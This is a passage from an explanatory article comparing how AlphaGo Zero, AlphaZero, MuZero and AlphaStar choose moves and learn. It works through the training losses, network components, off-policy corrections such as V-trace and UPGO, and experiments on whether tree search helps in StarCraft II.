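The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. If the network gave a position 0.4 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96, whereas a forecast of −0.8 would make it 0.04. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the search probabilities π. In the example with three moves, the term is about 1.08 if the network gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and 0.97 if it matches π exactly. The third term, with c set to 0.0001, discourages large weights, which again guards against overfitting.

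The loop depends on π being a better guide than p. Suppose the network gives its favourite move a probability of 0.6, but the search finds a strong reply to it. The move's average value falls, later simulations try other moves, and one of those ends up with the most visits. Training then shifts the network toward that move, so the next search starts from the improved choice and can use its simulations on harder questions. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), the search improves the policy as long as the value estimates are accurate enough. Training on the results of games played with search improves those estimates.

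The search provides a far more informative training signal than the 2016 policy gradient, which used a single win or loss to judge every move in the game. It provides a separate target for each position, before the result is known. The value output still gets only one independent result per game, which can slow its training, according to the same 2023 paper.

*Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that the improvement is not guaranteed if the search is very short. AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations are about six for each legal move in a typical position. But *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that a later program, MuZero, still improved quickly at the video game Ms. Pac-Man when trained with only six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions.

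AlphaGo Zero also checks that its network isn't getting worse. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it in generating training games only if it wins more than 55 percent. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. The resulting program was stronger than both the version that beat Lee Sedol and a network of the same design trained on human games. AlphaGo Master, which beat the professionals online in January 2017, used the same network design, training algorithm and search, but it kept the rollouts and handcrafted inputs and began by learning to imitate human games.

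### From Go to chess and shogi

Go suits this kind of network unusually well. Its rules are the same at every point of the board, and rotating a position doesn't change its meaning. Chess lacks both properties, since pawns only move forward and a queen can cross the board in one move. AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), nevertheless applied almost the same loop to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

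AlphaZero differs little from AlphaGo Zero. It predicts the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can be drawn. It doesn't use rotated copies of positions, and it updates one network continuously instead of testing each new version against the best. The network chooses among 362 possible moves in Go, 4,672 in chess and 11,259 in shogi, though most of the chess and shogi moves are illegal in any given position. AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours of training, and the fully trained versions beat a leading program in each.

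AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for its opponent Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Its creators suggest that averaging helps explain why so few were enough. A conventional search passes the best line's score up to the root, so one badly misjudged position can decide the move. AlphaZero's Q averages the network's evaluations of many positions, so the network's errors tend to cancel out.

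### Why the method needs exact rules and a full view

Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, describes AlphaZero in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) as a system that could master any two-player game of perfect information. The search needs a full view of the board and the exact rules. The rules determine each new position, the legal moves and, if a simulation reaches the end of a game, the winner.

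The three-day run produced 4.9 million games. At about 150 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, that required more than a trillion simulations, nearly all of which had to produce a new board. A simulator's mistakes would also add up along a line of play. If it got the result of one move in a hundred wrong, a sequence of 20 moves would contain an error about 18 percent of the time, and in Go a single misplaced stone can decide whether a group survives.

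MuZero loosened this requirement. Its search uses a model it learned during training, and Schrittwieser and colleagues report that it matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without using the games' rules in its search. MuZero still had to play real games to learn, and they note that it does not directly address games of imperfect information.

The need for a full view of the game is harder to remove. Even in Go, the stones on the board don't show which moves the rules against repetition forbid, so AlphaGo Zero also takes recent positions as input. No such fix exists when the opponent is hiding something. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets two points instead of one whenever either player chooses scissors. The best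 strategy is to play rock 40 percent of the time, paper 40 percent and scissors 20 percent.

Suppose a program searches one move ahead and scores each option against an opponent who plays this best strategy. Rock loses one point 40 percent of the time and wins two points 20 percent of the time, so it averages zero. Paper and scissors also average zero. Because the three scores are equal, the search cannot recover the 40-40-20 mixture from them. If it picks rock every time, an opponent who notices will play paper and win every round.

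In Go, the opponent sees each stone before answering it, so a move's value doesn't depend on how often a player makes it. In rock-paper-scissors, the value of rock depends on how often the player chooses it, so a value network has no single correct number to learn.

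## How does AlphaStar choose actions and learn?

AlphaStar chooses each action with a single pass through a neural network, without first searching through possible continuations. Whatever AlphaGo gains from searching during a match therefore has to be in AlphaStar's weights before the match begins. The policy, which Vinyals and colleagues write as π(a | s, z), gives the probability of action a given s, all observations and actions since the start of the game, and z, a short description of a strategy from a human game.

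### What the network receives

Suppose AlphaStar is playing Protoss, and eight of its Stalkers, walking machines that shoot from a distance, are standing outside the enemy base. The preprint by Vinyals and colleagues lists the three kinds of input that the network receives at this moment:

- a list of up to 512 units, buildings and resource fields, with the type, owner, position, health and current orders of each, the time until its weapon can fire again, and several other properties
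- a map of 128 × 128 squares, with layers for the height of the ground, what is currently visible, and where units can walk or build
- single facts such as the player's minerals and gas, the size of the army, the upgrades, the time, and the position of the camera

A Go position can be stored in a single format because a stone's only properties are its colour and its place on the grid. A StarCraft unit has dozens of properties, and the number of units keeps changing, so an image is a poor way to store them.

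The list also includes some information that a human player must remember or work out, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy unit. For enemy units outside the simulated camera, it gives only the owner, the position and whether the entry is current or a remembered snapshot.

### Combining the inputs

A separate network encodes each kind of input as numbers that later layers can use.

A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, encodes the list of units, whose order makes no difference. Its central operation, self-attention, updates each unit's description with information from the others. For every pair of units, the network computes a score for how much one matters to the other. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then adds the weighted average of the other descriptions to the unit's own. If three enemy units score 2, 1 and 0 for one Stalker,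 their weights are proportional to e², e¹ and e⁰, which gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. So most of the information added to the Stalker's description comes from the first enemy.

AlphaStar processed units with a three-layer transformer, according to *Perceiver IO* (2021), a DeepMind paper that describes replacing that transformer. The transformer produced 256 numbers for each unit, plus a summary that averaged over all the units.

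A residual convolutional network encodes the map. It uses sliding filters, as AlphaGo's network does, and each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. AlphaGo's network works at the full 19 × 19 resolution throughout, while AlphaStar's network first shrinks the map to 16 × 16, according to *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II* (Yekun, 2019), a set of notes on DeepMind's technical description. A plain feed-forward network, in which every output depends on every input, encodes the single facts.

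Many decisions depend on both units and terrain. For example, whether the eight Stalkers should attack may depend on whether the enemy's soldiers are at the top of a narrow ramp. AlphaStar combines the two kinds of information using what Vinyals and colleagues call scatter connections. The network reduces each unit's description to 32 numbers and writes them into the map at the unit's position, so the convolutional filters can process the soldiers and the ramp together.

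The three encoded inputs then go into a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and learns what to store, keep and erase. AlphaStar's LSTM has three layers of 384 units. AlphaStar needs this memory because the fog of war hides enemy units that are out of sight. If a scout saw ten enemy soldiers a minute ago and they have since walked out of sight, the current list of units no longer includes them, and only the memory can preserve that information. AlphaGo needs no such memory because every stone is always visible on the board.

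### Building an order one part at a time

AlphaStar cannot give each of its 10^26 or so possible actions a probability of its own, as AlphaGo does with the points of the board. It chooses the parts of an action in this order instead:

1. The action type, for instance "attack". Liu counts 564 types.
2. The delay, which is the number of game steps to wait before looking at the game again, from 1 to 128.
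3. Whether the units should act at once or finish their current orders first.
4. The units that will carry out the order, up to 64 of them.
5. The target, which is either a unit or one of 256 × 256 points on the map.

The network feeds each choice into the next one. Once it has chosen "build", a worker becomes a likely unit and open ground a likely target. This method is called auto-regressive, and language models write sentences the same way, with each word depending on the words before it.

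The probability of the whole order is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Suppose the network assigns "attack" a probability of 0.3, a delay of ten steps (0.45 seconds) 0.2, acting at once 0.95, this group of Stalkers 0.5, and this point on the map 0.02. The order then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.00057.

Dividing each action into these parts makes the number of possible actions manageable. The network computes 564 scores for the type, 128 for the delay, 2 for the queue, at most 64 × 512 for the units and 65,536 for the target point. The total is at most about 99,000 scores, which is far more than AlphaGo's 361 but far fewer than the 10^26 possible actions.

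AlphaStar chooses units with a pointer network. AlphaGo has a fixed output for each point on the board, but fixed outputs for units would have no stable meaning, because the seventeenth unit in the list may be a worker in one game and a Stalker in the next. The pointer network computes a query, a set of numbers describing the kind of unit to select next, and compares it with a corresponding set of numbers for every unit in the list. The closest matches get the highest probabilities. After picking one unit, the network updates the query and picks another. Irpan guessed from the January 2019 announcement that DeepMind chose this component because the number of units changes during a game.

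To choose a target on the map, the network has to recover the detail it lost when it shrank the map to 16 × 16. It doubles the resolution four times, to 256 × 256, reusing intermediate results from the map encoder.

AlphaGo plays its most visited move, while AlphaStar draws each part of its action at random according to the probabilities, after sharpening them slightly with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.8, which AlphaStar uses for the action type, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.66, 0.28 and 0.07. Over a game with more than a thousand decisions, random draws will sometimes produce a bad action, and a lower temperature makes this rarer. Mathieu and colleagues tested the change on a later agent that had only imitated human games. Its win rate against the strongest built-in opponent that plays by the normal rules rose from 84 to 88 percent, and an improved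 version of the agent went from 90 to 95 percent.

### The two networks side by side

| Part of AlphaStar | Its job | Counterpart in AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | encodes the list of units | none |
| Residual convolutional network | encodes the map | the convolutional network that reads the board |
| Feed-forward network | encodes single facts such as resources | none; a few input layers of the board image hold such facts |
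| Scatter connections | write the units onto the map | none; stones are already on the board image |
| Deep LSTM | carries memory between decisions | none; AlphaGo Zero reads the last eight turns |
| Sequence of outputs | builds an action from parts | a single choice among the points of the board |
| Delay output | decides when to look again | none; players take turns |
| Pointer network | picks the units | none |
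| Value network | helps to train the policy | the value network, which also guides the search in a match |
| No tree search | | Monte Carlo tree search |

AlphaStar has 139 million weights, but it uses only 55 million during a match. The value network, which is used only in training, presumably accounts for much of the difference. Each agent in the public matches ran on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

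Mathieu and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the network's size matters. They trained an improved version on human games and found that halving the width of its layers reduced the win rate against the built-in opponent from 83 to 76 percent, while halving the number of layers hardly changed it (82 percent).

### Which parts of the network mattered

To find out what each component contributed, Vinyals and colleagues added the components one at a time and trained each version only to imitate human players. The agents played Protoss and learned from games against all three races. The researchers measured how often each version beat the game's built-in elite opponent.

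| Version of the network | Win rate against the elite opponent |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% |
| + chooses its own delays | 7% |
| + pointer network | 36% |
| + transformer | 71% |
| + scatter connections | 87% |

AlphaGo has none of the four components that raised the win rate from 0 to 87 percent. This is evidence against the claim that techniques from Go were enough for StarCraft, at least for the network's design. The transformer and the pointer network came from research on language and other sequences, and the transformer was only about two years old. Irpan was surprised by how many recent ideas DeepMind had combined, many of them from the previous year. The January version described by DeepMind (2019) already had a transformer, an LSTM and a pointer network. Someone forecasting only from AlphaGo would have had no reason to expect these parts to become available when they did.

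The results in the table depend on the order in which the researchers added the components, so they don't measure the value of each component by itself. Scatter connections added 16 points on top of a transformer, but they might have added far more without one. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a later StarCraft agent, at first used convolutional layers instead of a transformer to capture how units interact, along with scatter connections and a reverse operation. Its final network went back to a transformer.

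Another test suggests that the exact form of the transformer was not essential. *Perceiver IO* replaced it with a different attention network that needed less than a third of the arithmetic, and the imitating agent again won 87 percent of games against the elite opponent. The new network also related the units to one another, so the test provides little evidence about whether a program could do without that step.

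The memory is the most puzzling part of the agent, because Mathieu and colleagues found that adding an LSTM made it better at predicting human players' actions but worse at winning. After training on human games, the version without memory won 84 percent of games against the built-in opponent and the version with an LSTM won 70 percent. A version that used a transformer as memory won 85 percent, and 89 percent with twice as much training.

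One possible explanation is that a network with memory learns to predict a player's next action from that player's habits and previous actions, which helps with prediction but not with winning. The experiment shows that a network that imitates people better can play worse. This matters because DeepMind chose and tuned AlphaStar's components by how well they did in imitation learning. But the experiment covered only imitation, with one trained model per setting and a computer opponent that may not exploit forgetfulness, so it doesn't show that AlphaStar would have done as well against professionals without a memory.

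Later projects largely kept AlphaStar's design. TStarBot-X has the same main components but a smaller LSTM. DI-star, which *TacticCraft* (2025) builds on, also has a transformer for the units, an LSTM and a set of action outputs.

### What the training rewards

AlphaStar's network first learns to imitate human games, then improves through reinforcement learning. At the end of each game, the agent receives a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Agents are also penalized for straying from the human policy and can earn extra rewards for following a human strategy z.

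Many reinforcement learning programs discount rewards, counting them for less the further away they are. AlphaStar does not. With a discount of 1 percent per decision, a win 1,250 decisions away would count for 0.99^1,250, or about 0.0000035, of its full value, and AlphaStar would learn almost nothing about its opening from the result.

The learning rule belongs to a family called actor–critic methods, in which a policy (the actor) chooses actions and a value network (the critic) judges how they turned out. After a game, the rule changes the policy's weights in proportion to

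(G − V) · ∂ log π(a | s, z) / ∂θ

Here V is the value network's forecast before the action, G is an estimate of how the game went afterwards, and θ is the weights. AlphaGo's 2016 self-play stage used the same rule, in the version that subtracts the value network's estimate from the result. AlphaStar therefore learns more like the first AlphaGo than like AlphaGo Zero, which learned from its search.

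Because of hidden information, a StarCraft position may have no single correct value. This matters less for AlphaStar than it would for a program that searches, because AlphaStar never uses the values to compare actions during a match. Its value network only has to estimate the current agent's average result against its current opponents, which is well defined.

Hidden information still makes the training signal noisy. Suppose AlphaStar attacks while the opponent has twenty soldiers hidden in the fog, and it loses the game. The game looked even from AlphaStar's observations, so a value network that receives only those returns 0, and the attack gets a signal of −1. A value network that also receives the opponent's observations might have returned −0.6 before the attack, because AlphaStar was already far behind. The attack then gets a signal of only −0.4, since the estimate already included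 the rest of the loss.

AlphaStar's value network receives both players' observations, but only during training. The policy never receives the opponent's observations, and AlphaStar doesn't use the value network in matches, so it has no hidden information when it plays. The extra observations also don't bias what the policy learns, because subtracting the network's forecast, which doesn't depend on the chosen action, leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged and only makes the updates vary less.

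### Learning from slightly outdated games

For each agent in training, one set of computers runs 16,000 matches at the same time while another set updates the agent's weights. The computers running the matches fetch new weights every ten seconds, and the training process uses each stretch of play twice. The policy therefore learns from games played by a slightly older version of itself, which researchers call off-policy learning.

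The standard remedy is to weight each action by the ratio between its probability under the current policy and its probability under the older policy that chose it. If the older policy gave an action 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.1, the action counts half as much. V-trace, a method from an earlier DeepMind system, caps these ratios so that no single action gets a very large weight, and AlphaStar sets the cap at 1. To work out how a later event should affect an earlier action, V-trace multiplies the ratios of all the actions in between.

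That product shrinks quickly in StarCraft. If each of the five parts of an action has become 10 percent less likely under the current policy, the ratio for the whole action is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. After ten such actions the product is about 0.005, so an event ten decisions later has almost no influence. Actions that have become more likely cannot offset this, because their ratios are capped at 1.

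Much of this correction is also unnecessary, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to StarCraft's many near-duplicate actions. Suppose the older policy sent the Stalkers to point A with a probability of 2 percent and to the neighbouring point B with a probability of 1 percent, and the current policy reverses these probabilities. If the older policy chose A, the ratio is 0.5, even though the two points are practically the same place and the combined probability of sending the Stalkers there is still 3 percent.

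DeepMind's solution has two parts. For the policy, AlphaStar keeps V-trace, because learning without a correction is unstable, but it corrects the action type, the delay and the remaining parts of the action separately, as if they were independent. In the example, the ratio for the action type alone is 0.9, and after ten actions the product is 0.35 instead of 0.005. The parts are not fully independent, since the network chooses each one based on the earlier ones, but treating them this way lets the policy learn from events further in the future.

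For the value network, AlphaStar drops the correction and uses an older method, TD(λ). The target for each forecast is a blend of the next forecast and what happened later, with λ setting the balance:

target now = reward + (1 − λ) · next forecast + λ · next target

If the forecasts at the last three decisions of a won game are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1, and λ is 0.8, the target for the last forecast is 1. The target for the middle one is 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.78, and the target for the first is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.78 = 0.72. The network learns to raise all three forecasts. Because the games come from an older policy, the targets are slightly wrong for the current one. Vinyals and colleagues accept this bias because the targets vary less.

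### Crediting the good parts of a game

In a long game, a player may open well but lose after a later blunder, or blunder and still win. A learning rule that uses only the final result reinforces or discourages all of the player's actions together. DeepMind added another policy update, the upgoing policy update (UPGO), which trains the policy on stretches of play that went better than expected.

UPGO replaces G in the learning rule with an "upgoing return". From each decision, this return follows the actual game for as long as the next action does at least as well as the value network predicted. When the next action does worse, the network's prediction at that point replaces the rest of the game. An action does at least as well as predicted if the prediction after it, or the final result if the game has ended, is at least as high as the prediction before it.

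The same three decisions show how this works. The forecasts are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1, and the game ends in a win.

- The return for the third action is the result of the game, 1.
- The return for the second action depends on how the third one did. The forecast before the third action was −0.1 and the result was 1, which is better, so the win passes back and the return is again 1.
- The return for the first action depends on how the second one did. The forecast was 0.5 before the second action and −0.1 after it, which is worse. UPGO therefore stops there and uses the forecast of 0.5.

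If the same game had ended in a loss, the third action would also have done worse than expected, and the returns would be 0.5, −0.1 and −1. The policy learns from the return minus the forecast.

| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the action | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Upgoing return, game won | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Signal, game won | +0.3 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| Upgoing return, game lost | 0.5 | −0.1 | −1 |
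| Signal, game lost | +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.9 |

The first action raised AlphaStar's prospects from 0.2 to 0.5, and it gets the same credit whether the game ends in a win or a loss. A rule based on the final result would have given it +0.8 after a win and −1.2 after a loss, mostly because of what happened later.

UPGO is deliberately optimistic. After the win, it reinforces the second action even though the forecast fell sharply right after it, because the third action rescued the game. The V-trace update runs alongside UPGO and passes bad results back to earlier actions as well as good ones, which limits the errors this causes. Both updates depend on the forecasts, and if the value network misjudges a position, UPGO cuts off the return at the wrong step.

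AlphaGo Zero has less need for such a method because its search already compares alternatives to each move, whereas AlphaStar can only compare the outcome of its actions with what its value network predicted.

### Testing the learning rule

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the learning rule on one map, Kairos Junction, in Protoss-versus-Protoss games, with a limit of 10^10 training steps. Every agent trained against the same ten early Protoss agents from AlphaStar's league, so that differences in opponents could not affect the comparison. The researchers compared the agents by average win rate.

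With V-trace alone, the agent won 49 percent of its games. Training the value network with TD(λ) raised this to 73 percent. Adding UPGO raised it to 82 percent, which removed a third of the remaining losses.

Removing the opponent's observations from the value network's input reduced AlphaStar's win rate from 82 to 22 percent, a bigger drop than removing TD(λ) and UPGO together. In Go, the value network always receives information about both sides. DeepMind could give AlphaStar's value network the same information during training only because it controlled both players in the training games.

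These experiments are narrow. Ten fixed opponents from early in the league are much easier to prepare for than the varied human players on a ladder, and a rule that matters at this level might matter more or less near the top. DeepMind also tested UPGO only as an addition to the other two methods, so the nine-point gain might not hold with a different rule for the value network.

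## What does AlphaStar lose by not searching ahead?

In Go, researchers can measure how much search helps by turning it off and letting the same network play alone. Silver and colleagues did this with the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. Without search, the network played the move to which it gave the highest probability. In the tournament used to rate the programs, every other program had five seconds per move.

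| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

A gap of 200 points on this scale means the stronger side wins about 75 percent of games. The 2,130 points between AlphaGo Zero and its own network correspond to odds of about 200,000 to 1. Such odds are too long to confirm by playing games, but search clearly accounts for a very large part of the program's strength. By the same formula, AlphaGo Zero without search in its matches would win about 37 percent of its games against AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui, and about 2 percent against AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol.

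Even this comparison understates how much search contributed, because the network reached its rating of 3,055 by learning to copy the choices of a program that searched. AlphaStar never learned from search, and the rating doesn't show how strong a network trained without it would become.

An experiment on the video game Ms. Pac-Man comes closer to that situation. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the training method of MuZero, which learns from search much as AlphaGo Zero does, with one that uses no search. With the same network size and amount of training, the new version learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. They suspect that search gives a stronger learning signal than the other method's noisy estimates.

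The value of search during play also seems to vary a great deal from game to game. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger with searches of up to ten seconds, about 100 times as long as those in its training. Across 57 Atari video games, its average score stopped improving at around 100 simulations, and it already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to using the network alone. This may be because MuZero's model of the Atari games was less accurate, or because the network had already learned most of what search could add. StarCraft II combines fast control, as in Atari, with plans that take minutes to pay off, so the Go figure may not apply to it.

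### Why AlphaStar does without search

AlphaStar cannot search ahead during a match as AlphaGo does, because the fog of war hides the exact position, the game engine is too slow to simulate many continuations, and there are too many possible actions to compare.

DeepMind left out search partly for practical reasons. In a public Q&A after the January 2019 matches, David Silver, a senior researcher on both projects, said that the most effective approach so far had used neither tree search nor a model of the game. He added that the team had been unable to try every direction and that these methods might still prove fruitful. Later research has found ways to search without a simulator and to handle a very large number of possible moves, but hidden information about the opponent has proved harder to deal with.

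### Searching with a learned model

MuZero replaces the simulator with three functions that it learns from experience:

- The representation function turns the observations so far into a set of numbers called the hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, like AlphaGo Zero's network.

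The search then works as in AlphaZero, except that the dynamics function replaces the rules. Each simulation calls the dynamics function and the prediction function at most once each, so it takes about as much computation as a simulation in AlphaZero.

To train the functions, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes its first position, and then feeds in the next five actions the player took. Training adjusts all three functions so that the predictions after each action match the search's move probabilities, the result of the game and any rewards. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board. In a StarCraft version, it would need to reflect that an attack is likely to fail, but not where every soldier stands.

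Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, with a network of 16 blocks of layers instead of AlphaZero's 20. Search with a learned model can therefore be very strong, at least when both players see everything.

The original MuZero model predicts a single next state for each action, which is a limitation in a game with hidden information. Suppose the enemy is equally likely to have a large army or a small one, and the player doesn't know which. Count a win as 1, an even game as 0 and a loss as −1. An immediate attack beats the small army and loses to the large one, so it averages 0. A player who scouts first can attack a small army and defend against a large one to reach an even game, which averages 0.5. A model that predicts only one state after scouting cannot plan a separate response to each finding, so it has to rely on its estimate of how players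 usually do after scouting. Stochastic MuZero, a later version described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lets an action lead to several chance outcomes. That would allow separate plans, but the program would still have to learn how likely each outcome is, which depends on what the opponent has been doing out of sight.

### Searching only some of the actions

Even with a good model, a program cannot compare 10^26 actions. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with Sampled MuZero, which draws a small number of actions from its own policy at each point in the search and considers only those.

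Suppose the policy gives three orders probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over thousands of others. The program draws ten orders and gets the first one six times, the second three times and the third once. The search then compares these three orders, using their shares of the draws (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) as starting probabilities. If it started from the policy's original probabilities, it would count each order's probability twice, once when drawing and again when searching. Drawing four times as many orders halves the typical sampling error.

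Hubert and colleagues tested the method on Go, where the full list has 362 moves. They trained versions that considered 15, 25, 50 or 100 sampled moves, with one training run for each. The version with 50 came close to the strength of a program that could search all 362. The method also worked on simulated robots, including a humanoid with 56 controls, where trying every combination would be impossible.

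*MALinZero* (2025) uses another shortcut for teams of agents. It estimates a reward for each agent's own action and uses those estimates to guide the search over combinations of actions. Ten units with ten options each have 10 billion combinations but only 100 individual actions. The shortcut helps most when the team's reward is roughly the sum of the individual rewards. In a StarCraft battle it often isn't, for instance when several units must fire at the same target to destroy it.

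Search can therefore handle the large number of actions in principle, provided that the policy already gives good actions a reasonable probability. If the policy gives the right order a probability of 1 percent and the program draws 20 orders, the search misses it 82 percent of the time (0.99^20). Sampled search can choose well among actions the policy already makes likely, but it is poor at finding new ones.

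### Search in StarCraft II

DeepMind later tried this combination in StarCraft itself. For *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu and colleagues trained six agents only on about 1.4 million recorded human games. Each agent played all three races on ten maps. Two had a MuZero-style network with a learned model and differed only in whether they searched before acting. The other four used imitation learning, sometimes followed by reinforcement learning from recordings.

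The agents played against seven opponents: the strongest built-in opponent that follows the normal rules, and the six agents themselves. The researchers set the built-in opponent's Elo rating at 1,000. The table also gives each agent's lowest win rate against any single opponent.

| Agent | Elo | Win rate against its hardest opponent | Win rate against the built-in opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero-style network with search | 1,578 | 50% | 95% |
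| Emphatic offline actor–critic | 1,563 | 43% | 97% |
| Offline actor–critic | 1,548 | 43% | 98% |
| Imitation with extra training on top players' games | 1,485 | 36% | 95% |
| MuZero-style network without search | 1,425 | 30% | 92% |
| Imitation only | 1,380 | 25% | 88% |
| AlphaStar Final, for comparison | 2,968 | 100% | 100% |

Adding search to the MuZero-style network raised its rating by 153 points, so the version with search should win about 71 percent of games against the version without it. The researchers also tested both versions against the built-in opponent at many stages of training, and the one with search always did better.

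Search therefore helps in StarCraft II, but in this experiment it added far less than the 2,130 points it added in Go. Part of the difference comes from the design, because the search chose only the type of action and the delay before the next one. The imitation policy chose the units and the target, so search could not improve an attack by changing either. The model and the value estimates also came entirely from human games, which makes them less reliable in situations that people rarely reach.

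The search also doesn't work out the opponent's best reply. A Go search considers moves for both players in turn, so it can find a reply that refutes a move. The learned model in *AlphaStar Unplugged* takes only the agent's own actions as input and predicts what follows, including the effects of whatever the opponent does. The agent is therefore planning against the average opponent in the recordings. If most players in the data failed to punish a risky expansion, the search will tend to treat the expansion as safe.

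The two actor–critic agents are evidence that StarCraft agents can get much of this benefit without search. They started from the imitation policy and used the results of recorded games to make actions more or less likely. Their final ratings were within 30 points of the search agent's, and they beat the built-in opponent slightly more often than it did. Mathieu and colleagues point out that the search agent was slower to choose its actions, which is a disadvantage because StarCraft is played in real time.

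AlphaStar Final is a much larger exception to the idea that strong play needs search. An AlphaStar trained only on human games, with a separate network for each race and extra training on strong players' games, rated 1,545 on the same scale. Reinforcement learning against new opponents raised that to 2,968 without any search, a gain about nine times the 153 points from search. The exact gain is uncertain because AlphaStar Final beat every opponent in the comparison practically every time. It also used several orders of magnitude more computing power than the agents that learned only from recordings.

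### Why search during training failed

AlphaGo Zero improved because its network kept learning from its own searches. Mathieu and colleagues tried the same approach in StarCraft using recorded games, but the policy quickly collapsed to a few actions whose values it greatly overestimated.

To find out why, they trained a new network to copy the choices the original network made with search, which is one round of AlphaGo Zero's method. Search had improved the original network's play, but the new network with search played worse than both the new network alone and the original network with search.

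They suspect that search picks actions that rarely appear in the recordings, and that the value estimates for those actions are too high. Suppose, for example, that 20 actions are equally good, and the estimated value of each is off by a random error that averages zero. The search picks the action with the highest estimate. The largest of 20 such errors is on average about 1.9 times their typical size, so the chosen action regularly looks much better than it is. When the network learns to copy that choice, the next search starts from a policy further from human play, where the estimates are even less reliable.

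AlphaGo Zero can also overvalue a move, but it plays that move in its next games, loses some of them, and lowers its estimate. An agent that learns only from recorded games never gets that correction. Search during a match is safer because it happens only once. Its choices stay close to the human policy and don't become training data.

The failure also occurred without search. When the researchers trained an actor–critic agent and kept updating its value estimates to fit its changing policy, its win rate rose at first and then fell. The version in the table avoided this by keeping the value estimates from the human games fixed. The experiment therefore shows that repeated improvement from a fixed set of recordings is unstable, but not whether AlphaGo Zero's loop would work in StarCraft if the program could play new games.

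Computing power alone would not obviously rule out search in StarCraft II. With 50 simulations per decision, the number MuZero used for Atari, an agent would make about 62,500 model evaluations over a game of 1,250 decisions. AlphaGo Zero made about 240,000 per game of Go (150 moves with 1,600 simulations each). But StarCraft would also require running the game engine, encoding a much more complicated scene at every decision, and training many agents.

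### Looking ahead with a language model

*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses learned models in a simpler way. Its agent consists of two language models. One chooses actions, and the other, StarWM, predicts what a player will see five seconds later, given the current observation and the planned actions. StarWM learned to do this from about 50,000 examples.

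The agent proposes an action, StarWM predicts the result, and the agent then keeps or changes its choice. In one case the agent proposed building a Supply Depot, which raises the limit on the number of units. StarWM predicted that this would leave only 50 minerals while the player still had room for 18 more units, so the agent trained a worker instead.

This step raised the agent's win rate by 30, 15 and 30 percent against three levels of built-in opponent, from "Hard" to "VeryHard". The games were all Terran against Terran on one simple map, and these opponents are much weaker than a professional. The step compares one plan with one prediction and doesn't search a tree, but the results show that even a short look ahead can help a weak player.

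StarWM's prediction errors are more informative than the win rates. Zhang and colleagues compared the model with a baseline that assumes nothing changes in five seconds. StarWM's error was 0.19 for the player's minerals, compared with 0.49 for the baseline, and 3.46 for the positions of the player's own forces, compared with 8.37. For the positions of the enemy's forces, StarWM did worse than the baseline, with an error of 18.09 compared with 16.13. The model had learned how a player's own economy develops but had not learned to predict the opponent, which a search must do to deal with threats.

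### The dispute over whether search is essential

*AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress*, posted on the forum LessWrong a few days after the October 2019 paper, is the best-known argument that AlphaStar lacks something important because it doesn't look ahead. Its author wrote that AlphaStar has no representation of thoughts such as "if I did X then they could do Y". An AlphaStar agent stops choosing X only after other agents have learned Y and beaten it often enough. The author thought that for AlphaStar to explore as many strategies as people do, this process would take more computing power than even DeepMind could afford.

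A commenter objected that AlphaZero's network plays at a professional level without search, even in positions that never came up in training, and found it hard to see how that differs from reasoning. In a separate forum thread, *is alphazero any good without the tree search*, a reply also rated the network as professional but not superhuman. AlphaGo Zero's ratings support both estimates, since its network alone was about as strong as AlphaGo Fan.

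Another participant answered that this network had learned from search. During training, AlphaGo Zero benefited from the games it played and, less directly, from the many lines it explored only in search. A program without search learns only from the games it plays. Search is especially useful against tricks that are easy to refute. Serious players never try them, so a program that copies serious players doesn't learn the refutation.

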